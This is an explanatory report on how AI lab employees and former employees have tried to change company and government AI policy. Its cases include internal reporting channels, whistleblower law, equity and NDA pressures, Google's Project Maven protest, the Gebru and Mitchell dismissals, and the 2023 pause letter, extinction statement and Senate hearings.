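# When AI lab researchers speak out to change national policy

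## Who the insiders are, what binds them and how they can speak

Since 2018, people who build AI systems have repeatedly tried to change how governments and their own employers handle the technology. They have signed open letters, resigned publicly, filed complaints, gone to court and testified to lawmakers, mostly in the United States and often against their employer's wishes. Most of them worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Insiders are current and former employees of these labs and, in a few cases, board members. An intervention is any deliberate attempt they make to change policy.

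### One researcher's options

Suppose a researcher tests new models for dangerous abilities. Her lab will release a model in ten days, and she thinks the tests were too short to show whether it could help someone build a weapon. She has about seven ways to object, and each usually has worse consequences for her than the one before.

A researcher risks almost nothing by telling her manager, though the manager may also be responsible for the deadline. Her next option is the company's internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a safety committee. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can write to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that the same team manages. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report danger or wrongdoing in the industry, wrote in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the policy was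 the most comprehensive at any frontier lab.

The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. If it alleges misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people, and the company aims to send an update within 30 days. If it raises a concern about AI safety, Compliance instead asks experts whether the right decision makers had enough information, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. If executives have already heard the researcher's objection and chosen to ship, the review can end there. The policy sets no deadline for this review, and her model ships in ten days. She would get an investigator if she could show that colleagues had intentionally broken the company's testing rules, because that counts as misconduct.

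The board is the next step up. At OpenAI, Compliance can, at its discretion, pass a safety concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. A researcher who writes directly to a board member bypasses the chief executive.

Outside the company, she could approach a regulator or a legislator. OpenAI tells staff that they may do either without notifying the company, and points them to bodies including Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and a hotline run by California's attorney general. But a hasty release may break no law, leaving a regulator little to enforce. A legislator can ask questions in public but cannot stop the release, and may want a witness who is willing to be named. By this point she would be a whistleblower, someone who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation. Statutes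 shield only some whistleblowers from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern. Lawyers call a report that meets a statute's conditions a protected disclosure.

Going to the press is quicker and riskier. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, and most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. European staff have slightly more freedom to speak publicly because, according to the policy's appendix, EU law may protect a public disclosure in a few circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

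Last, she can resign, but she then gives up her salary, her access to the evidence and any say in the next release. If she leaves without explaining why, nobody outside the lab learns anything.

Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won awards from the agency had first raised the matter inside their organisation. Those figures come from finance and cover only people whose tips succeeded. Internal reporting looks weaker in AI. When AIWI interviewed current and former lab staff, a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using it. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may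 be warier than their colleagues, so these responses are evidence that some staff distrust the systems, but a poor guide to how many do. Labs also differ a good deal. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, some have embraced legal protections for whistleblowers, while one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

### Why governments depend on insiders

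A government can learn something about most dangerous products without the maker's help, for example by sampling the river below a chemical plant. Outsiders can also probe an AI model, but only after its release, and they still cannot see the company's own test results, its record of incidents or its plans. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

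The gap is widest for models that a lab uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. A regulator must show that the law covers such a model before it can demand information about it, but coverage depends on facts the regulator lacks, such as the computing power used in training and what the model can do. Rules that require companies to report incidents help only after something has gone wrong.

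An employee can tell the regulator where to look. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that a central office for receiving and investigating tips could be a "force multiplier", making many other AI rules more effective by helping to uncover breaches. That is plausible, but it demands a lot of individual employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an employee has to notice the problem, understand that it matters legally and accept a risk to her career even where the law is on her side.

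### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for her choice come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman about how people respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives their objections a chance to work.

When leaving (exit) is easy, fewer people bother to object (voice), but those who do get a better hearing because the organisation knows they could go. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article revisiting the book, added that the subject of the complaint matters too. People who dislike a food's taste switch brands, but they protest if it is a health hazard. When the public interest is at stake, some people find the effort of objecting rewarding in itself. He also noted that leaving silently conveys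 hardly any information, while people who complain can explain in detail what is wrong.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2016), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested part of this on American airlines. They collected about four million tweets from 2012 to 2014 and compared the 41% that had some sign of location with local records of late and cancelled flights. When an airline's delays in a city rose by one standard deviation, tweets to or about it rose by 0.07 standard deviations if it had a small share of local flights, and by about 0.16 if it ran more than half of them. So people complained more where they had fewer alternatives. The researchers' explanation is that a dominant airline earns more from each loyal customer and so has more reason to make amends, and they found that airlines did reply more often to their valuable customers. Passengers are a loose stand-in for employees, because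 tweeting is free and an airline can't fire a passenger.

AI researchers have plenty of other places to work. By June 2026 Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had left for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after people can tell which ideas are worth trying, have run very large experiments before and attract other talented researchers. Hirschman's theory predicts that a lab should take objections from such scarce researchers seriously. But it also predicts that many of them will leave without saying anything, because they can easily move elsewhere, and that their old lab will then have fewer critics.

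Hirschman also described how dissatisfied customers can keep switching among equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and none learns that anything is wrong. The figures for AI labs fit this pattern only partly, because they show engineers moving mostly in one direction. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Managers at a lab that is losing engineers can learn something from such figures, but not what the lab did wrong. Axios lists researchers' motives as including money, computing power, a lab's prospects and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly.

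A researcher who thinks one lab is careless can move to a better one. If she thinks competition is pushing all the labs to hurry, moving won't help, and only the government is left to appeal to. By Hirschman's reasoning, the loudest public objections should come from people whose complaint is about the whole industry.

### Contracts and the price of speaking

Contracts change what a researcher risks by speaking out. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her from revealing confidential information, such as her test results. A non-disparagement clause forbids her from criticizing the company, even if she uses only public facts. If she had signed only an NDA, she could still publish an essay calling her old employer reckless, provided it revealed no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid the essay.

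Pay matters as much as these promises. Labs give staff much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar units. Equity vests, or becomes theirs, in stages, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Even vested equity in a private company is hard to sell because it isn't traded on a stock exchange. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale where they can sell some of their equity for cash. The company can influence who takes part and how much each person sells.

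A hypothetical researcher has $150,000 in savings and a grant worth $4 million at the company's latest valuation, vesting evenly over four years. She has been there for two years, so $2 million has vested, and she has sold none of it. A rival would hire her immediately and replace her unvested $2 million, so she would lose no money by leaving quietly.

But suppose she sees a one-in-four chance that, if she criticises the lab in public, it will find a way to cancel her vested equity or exclude critics from every future sale. Her expected loss is a quarter of $2 million, or $500,000. Now suppose a tender offer due in six months will let her sell $1 million.

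| | Speaks now, private lab | Speaks after the tender offer | Speaks now, listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Already sold for cash | none | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Still exposed | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | none |
| Expected loss at one in four | $500,000 | $375,000 | none |

If she waits, her expected loss from speaking falls by $125,000 and she has a million dollars in the bank, but the model will have been released months earlier. If the company's valuation triples, her expected loss from speaking immediately would rise from $500,000 to $1.5 million, even though the danger she wants to report hasn't changed.

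Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, withdrew a policy that threatened vested equity in 2024. Not every employer has the same hold over its researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, have offered researchers large packages that vest quickly and can become cash, sometimes within months.

### How American policy changes

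An insider who wants a new rule can go to several places, including Congress. A congressional committee can hold a hearing and question witnesses even if no one has proposed a law. A bill becomes law only if the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee. In the Senate, opponents can block most of the others unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

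Federal agencies write detailed rules, but only under powers that Congress has given them. Presidents can direct agencies by executive order, but a successor can cancel the order. States also pass their own laws unless Congress overrides them. California's laws matter more than most states' because several frontier labs have their headquarters there, so it can set terms for much of the industry while Congress is still debating.

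An intervention can therefore succeed to very different degrees. The outcomes form a rough ladder.

| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Attention | Journalists, experts or officials take up the insiders' claim |
| Company concession | The employer changes a contract, a policy or a plan |
| Hearing | Lawmakers question witnesses on the issue |
| Bill | A lawmaker introduces text that would meet some of the demand |
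| Law | The text takes legal force |
| Changed safety practice | A lab tests, secures or releases its models differently |

Insiders can change what a lab does without first changing the law. A company may change its testing the week after a complaint, without any hearing. A law may also pass without affecting the lab's work. Changes inside a lab are the hardest outcome to check, because the labs hold the evidence.

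What happens after researchers speak out may have other causes. A lawmaker may have drafted the bill months earlier, or one alarming event may have prompted both the researchers' letter and the hearing that followed. Documents sometimes show a link. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to guide the state's lawmakers, cites a 2024 open letter by AI company staff in its discussion of whistleblowers. The citation proves that the letter got attention, but not whether California would have protected whistleblowers without it.

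Comparing OpenAI with other labs strengthens the case that the scandal over its exit terms led it to publish its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI published the policy in October 2024, after the terms were revealed. A year later, xAI and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that they had such policies but kept them private. Neither had been through a scandal of that size over exit terms. However, OpenAI was under several kinds of pressure that year, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

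## 2018 to 2021: Google staff protest over Project Maven and AI ethics

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract with the American military, and Google gave it up. Two years later the company parted with one leader of its AI ethics team after a dispute over a research paper, and soon afterwards dismissed the other. The staff petition that followed the first departure achieved much less than the 2018 protest. Dissent elsewhere in the technology industry helped produce California's Silenced No More Act in 2021, but the law offered little to anyone worried about dangerous AI.

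### How staff learned of Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) reported that the Pentagon wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. Google won part of the work that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal.

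Most staff outside the cloud division heard nothing about Project Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Questions then spread across internal message boards and a mailing list, and the press reported the story in March. Google told reporters Conger and Cameron that it was supplying open-source software that flagged images for human review, "for non-offensive uses only". Many employees were unconvinced, because an analyst who spots a truck in drone footage may be helping someone else to bomb it.

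Their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (reprinted in IT-Online, 2018). The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", but they asked nothing of Congress or the Pentagon.

Nearly 4,000 employees had signed the letter by May, and more than 4,000, or roughly 5% of full-time staff, had signed by June. About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of them complained about how managers had treated people's concerns. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

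### Why managers gave way

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Project Maven contract. Three people at the meeting said she told them the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Her remark is unusually direct evidence that the backlash led to the decision.

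Google was competing hard for engineers, which helps explain the decision better than the number of protesters alone. Around 95% of staff had not signed, and a company of some 80,000 people can replace a dozen. But the petitioners warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*. Managers had to worry about who might leave next and who might turn down a job offer.

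They also had to worry about people who stayed but refused to do certain work. Earlier in 2018, nine influential cloud engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed such features to compete for the most sensitive military work, including parts of a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. After hearing from the engineers, Google's top technical executive said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. The feature wasn't very difficult to build, so Google could have found others to do it. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal was nonetheless a catalyst for the larger protest.

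Managers had meanwhile lost some credibility. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but leaked documents later showed that Google expected $15 million at first and hoped for as much as $250 million a year. In an internal note on 8 June, Greene admitted that the figure was wrong and said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked too.

Giving way also cost Google little. It kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019, so it broke no agreement. Even if Maven had brought in $250 million a year, that would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion. The larger cost was future business, because executives had seen Maven as a way into other defence contracts.

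### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, six days after Greene's announcement, including a list of applications it would not pursue. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

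This was much narrower than a ban on warfare technology. In the same document, Google committed to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. Google had called the work non-offensive, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, denied that it was a weapons project. Google would decide such questions through internal reviews. According to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in 2019 that leaving Maven was a decision about "a discrete contract", not a broader statement about working with the Defense Department.

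### Where the work went

Maven continued without Google, but it used Google's technology for a while. In early 2019, Walker told staff that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers (The Intercept, 2019). The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which a different firm maintained, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and stopped its military work.

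Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, had hoped that Google would build something like a Google Earth for war, a digital map on which an officer could click on a dot and target it. When Google declined to renew its contract, he took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company he had worked with in Afghanistan, as Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. In 2022 American officers used it to give Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day.

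A five-year contract in 2024 was meant to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and its contract ceiling had passed $1 billion (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Harper also quoted a Pentagon official who credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Poland signed a contract for the system that November, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

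The protesters had power over Google because Google needed them. The Pentagon did not need them as long as other companies would sell it the same thing, and no law or military rule stopped those companies from doing so. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, which require, for example, that its systems be reliable and traceable, but do not ban any type of weapon. Shanahan said the biggest lesson he took from the dispute was the need for transparency, but Maven has been harder to study since then. Kraus notes that it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the controversy, and that its budget is classified.

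### How Google's promise ended

In February 2025, Google replaced its weapons and surveillance pledges with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google justified the change in *Responsible AI* by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Because the pledges were company policy rather than law, Google could remove them without a legislative vote.

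By then staff were in a weaker position to object. In 2024 Google dismissed employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Berger (2024) reported that the group behind the protest called the firings "clearly retaliatory". In 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite a letter from hundreds of employees.

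In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) asked Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, what had changed. Laura Nolan said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. She added that Google had learned from Maven too, and had shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. Those lists had helped spread the news in 2018.

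### Did the protest make anyone less safe?

Robert Work, who had approved Maven as deputy defense secretary, thought the protesters had put American lives at risk. He argued that Google was creating a "moral hazard" for itself and its employees, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). He accepted that Maven might help the military find and kill terrorists, but said it could also prevent terrorist attacks and mistaken strikes. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reported that he found it inconsistent for Google to refuse this work while running ventures in China that he believed indirectly helped the Chinese military.

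One member of the Maven team later wrote that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if nobody had delayed the project. Kraus reports that he blamed Google's resistance. Maven played no part in that strike, so the claim depends on how good its software would have been by then without the delay. Its early detections were wrong more than half the time, and troops in Somalia at first found it so useless that they disconnected it. The military also lost Google's algorithms because Apple bought a small firm, though it would not have been relying on that firm if Google had stayed. The protest probably delayed Maven, but nobody has shown by how much, or that avoiding the delay would have saved those ten people.

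Other critics say that the protest only moved the contract to Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. That is hard to reconcile with Work's argument, because the easier it was to replace Google, the less harm its departure can have done. The record is consistent with a short disruption followed by a full recovery. By 2019, Shanahan himself was fairly relaxed about the dispute, saying it was better to have had it then than on the verge of a conflict.

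It is also uncertain whether a faster Maven would have been safer. Better software can spot a child whom a tired analyst misses, but it can also let commanders strike many more targets, some of them near civilians.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's next big dispute with its AI staff was over research. Gebru and Mitchell jointly led its AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They argued that training ever larger models consumed a lot of energy, and that the people likely to suffer most from climate change would benefit least from the models. They also argued that the training text, mostly from the internet, was too vast for anyone to check and over-represented dominant views, and that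 because the models wrote fluently without understanding anything, readers could mistake their output for something a person meant. The paper called on developers to choose and document their data more carefully before building anything bigger.

In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice.

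Gebru asked who had objected and why. She set conditions for staying and wrote that, if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to criticise the company's record on diversity. Google responded that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited the email to the group as conduct it did not expect of a manager. Gebru said that Google had fired her. The two sides mostly agree about who wrote what, but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation. In Hirschman's terms, she used the threat of exit to strengthen her voice, which works only if an employer would rather make concessions than lose the person.

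About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a petition demanding an explanation and a stronger commitment to research integrity. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures and linked senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, but it did not reinstate her.

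Google dismissed Mitchell the same day. She had been using a script to search her own work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be accurate, because collecting proof of mistreatment may well break confidentiality rules. Mitchell testified to the Senate in 2024.

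Maven had been a small contract that Google could drop, but language models were becoming central to its business. The petitioners were also challenging managers' authority over what researchers published and whom the company employed. These differences may explain why they won so much less this time, despite gathering thousands of signatures.

Nine members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, wrote to Google in December 2020 to ask about Gebru's departure and the company's handling of research and bias. This counts as attention on the ladder of outcomes. Wyden and Clarke had already introduced a bill in 2019 to make companies assess their automated decision systems for bias, so the dispute cannot have inspired it. Neither that bill nor the new version they introduced in 2022 passed.

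### The Silenced No More Act

The law that did pass came mainly from a dispute at Pinterest, an image-sharing company. In 2020 two former employees, Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, publicly accused it of race and sex discrimination. Ozoma had signed an NDA. A 2018 California law prevented settlements from barring people from disclosing the facts of sexual harassment or sex discrimination claims, but it did not cover race, so Ozoma could point lawmakers to a specific gap to close. She worked on a bill with state senator Connie Leyva, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2021.

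The Act extended the 2018 protection to every kind of harassment and discrimination that California's employment law forbids, including those based on race, religion, disability and age. It also covered agreements that people sign during their employment or when they leave. Employers could no longer use a non-disparagement clause to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and had to write that exception into the agreement. Anyone offered a separation agreement got at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Companies could still keep settlement amounts and trade secrets confidential.

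Suppose an engineer leaves an AI lab in 2022 and signs a non-disparagement clause in return for severance pay. Under the Act, she could still tell a newspaper that her manager had denied her a promotion because she was Black, or disclose other workplace conduct that she had reasonable cause to believe was illegal. But if she said that the lab had tested a powerful model for too short a time, the lab could usually hold her to the clause, because no law then set a minimum amount of testing.

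## 2023: Public warnings, and OpenAI staff restore their chief executive

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the debate among people who build AI widened. Google's staff had earlier objected to particular uses of the technology and to how the company treated its critics. In the spring of 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists, and then the heads of three frontier labs, warned that humans might lose control of AI. That November, OpenAI's staff intervened over a different issue, forcing the return of the chief executive the board had just dismissed.

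### Three warnings in ten weeks

The first warning came eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter's recommendations to policymakers included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

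The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose work underlies modern AI, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). So did Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had registered a rival company, xAI, that month. But few people at the leading labs signed, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on language models the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

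Geoffrey Hinton did not sign either, according to Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Meta's Yann LeCun. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google after ten years. He wanted to discuss the dangers without worrying about Google's business, and said he could not do that while Google paid him, according to the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). He also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason.

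Hinton had also changed his mind about the technology. He had long believed that computer models were weaker than brains. By 2023 he thought they had a decisive advantage, because thousands of copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton now considered the threat to humanity fairly close.

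DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that Hinton denied leaving Google in order to criticise it. He said the company had acted "very responsibly", and that people would believe his praise more readily once he no longer worked there. Nothing he said suggested that a contract had silenced him. He felt that a paid employee should consider the damage to his employer, which is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty. Leaving freed him from that obligation, and because he explained himself at length, the public learned far more from his exit than from most. Few researchers could do the same, since he was near the end of his career and his reputation did not depend on Google.

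He proposed no policy, telling a conference that he had no simple solution to push. He said that stopping development might be rational but was unlikely, because companies and countries were competing.

In the third warning, a one-sentence statement published on 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to the labs. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

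| | Pause letter | Hinton's resignation | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to labs | Train nothing stronger than GPT-4 for six months | None | None |
| Request to governments | A moratorium if labs refuse, then a regulator, audits and liability | Nothing specific | Treat extinction as a global priority |
| Support from lab leaders | Very little | None needed | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

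Lab leaders joined once the public warning no longer included demands. The omission was partly deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message, and that many people in the industry had until then voiced such fears only in private. Signing the sentence carried almost no risk for a lab employee whose chief executive had also signed, and it committed neither of them to anything.

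### What officials did with the warnings

On 16 May, within two months of the pause letter, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus. Senator Josh Hawley asked all three whether they supported the letter's proposed six-month moratorium (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, transcript, 2024).

None of them defended the letter as written. Marcus had signed it, but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He cared more about stopping companies from releasing a system to 100 million people without outside review. Altman said the letter had the wrong frame, because what mattered was whether a model could pass audits and safety tests. He also said he did not know what everyone would do after a six-month pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he presented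 this as its existing schedule, not a concession. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, worried that foreign rivals would carry on. Senator Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing" and pointed out that no institution existed to enforce a pause.

Altman's own proposal got a much warmer reception. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that a new agency should license powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. He suggested that the rules apply above a threshold based on the computing power used in training or, preferably, on dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. Blumenthal told him that the committee had invited him because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls of AI. The pause letter, by contrast, supplied one line of questions at the hearing, which senators mostly justified by citing the arrival of ChatGPT and their failure to regulate social media.

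The extinction warnings came up at a second hearing, on 25 July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Blumenthal said that many experts beyond the three testifying had mentioned an existential threat, and that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. Amodei then gave a more specific warning than the May statement had. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside specialists and found that AI tools could supply, though unreliably, some of the expert steps that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. He thought the tools might supply all of those steps within two or three years, and he asked Congress to require safety tests before release.

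In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a licensing law, but Congress did not pass one. Hawley had predicted this in July, when he complained of constant talk about big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote.

On 30 October, President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government (Newser, *'Alarmed' Biden Wants to 'Move Fast' on AI*). The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold of the kind Altman had described in May. But the pause letter's signatories had also wanted governments to track computing power, and the idea was common among policy researchers, so the similarity does not show that the threshold came from Altman.

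Accounts from inside the White House emphasize other influences more than either letter. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the work, hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Biden in May, before they signed the extinction statement. Reed told reporters that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and hearing about software that clones a voice from three seconds of audio. PBS added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain.

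Much of the drafting help came from RAND, a research organisation. A critical letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, citing Politico, asserted that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. It also asserted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. The public letters may have made officials more willing to listen to all these people, though this is a presumption. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

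The link between the warnings and policy is better documented in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the same three lab heads on 24 May and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, he quoted the extinction statement in full. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and several labs agreed to voluntary government testing of new models. Sunak plainly found the statement useful, but it is harder to say whether he would have held the summit without it, since he had already heard from the lab heads.

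### The charge of self-interest

Many critics thought the executives were advertising, because a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. Talk of extinction could also distract officials from harms that AI systems were already causing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Associated Press that people should ask whose needs came first in the discussion of risk.

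A related worry was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Marcus warned senators that a licensing scheme could look like action while burdening small companies so heavily that only large ones survived. Hawley thought most federal agencies ended up serving the businesses they supervised, and preferred to let people sue. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy from within. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeated the claim but cautioned that officials' past ties to a think tank did not mean its donors dictated their opinions.

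Altman had tried to answer the point about small companies in May, when he told senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source developers should face lighter rules. This would still have protected the leaders from any newcomer that grew large enough to need a licence. Blumenthal said at the same hearing that industries often favour rules, "but not those rules". According to a June report in *Time*, OpenAI had done this in Europe by lobbying officials to soften parts of the EU's AI law. It had argued, for example, that its general-purpose models should not count as high risk.

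The marketing theory does not easily explain why scientists gave warnings at least as stark as Altman's. Hinton gave up a Google salary, and Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified alongside Amodei, were professors. The theory also fails to explain why Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement and IBM's witness opposed a new agency, although both firms would have gained from rules that shut out small rivals. The executives could well have believed what they signed and also expected to benefit from it. Signing the one-sentence statement required no sacrifice, so it does not show how much they were willing to give up.

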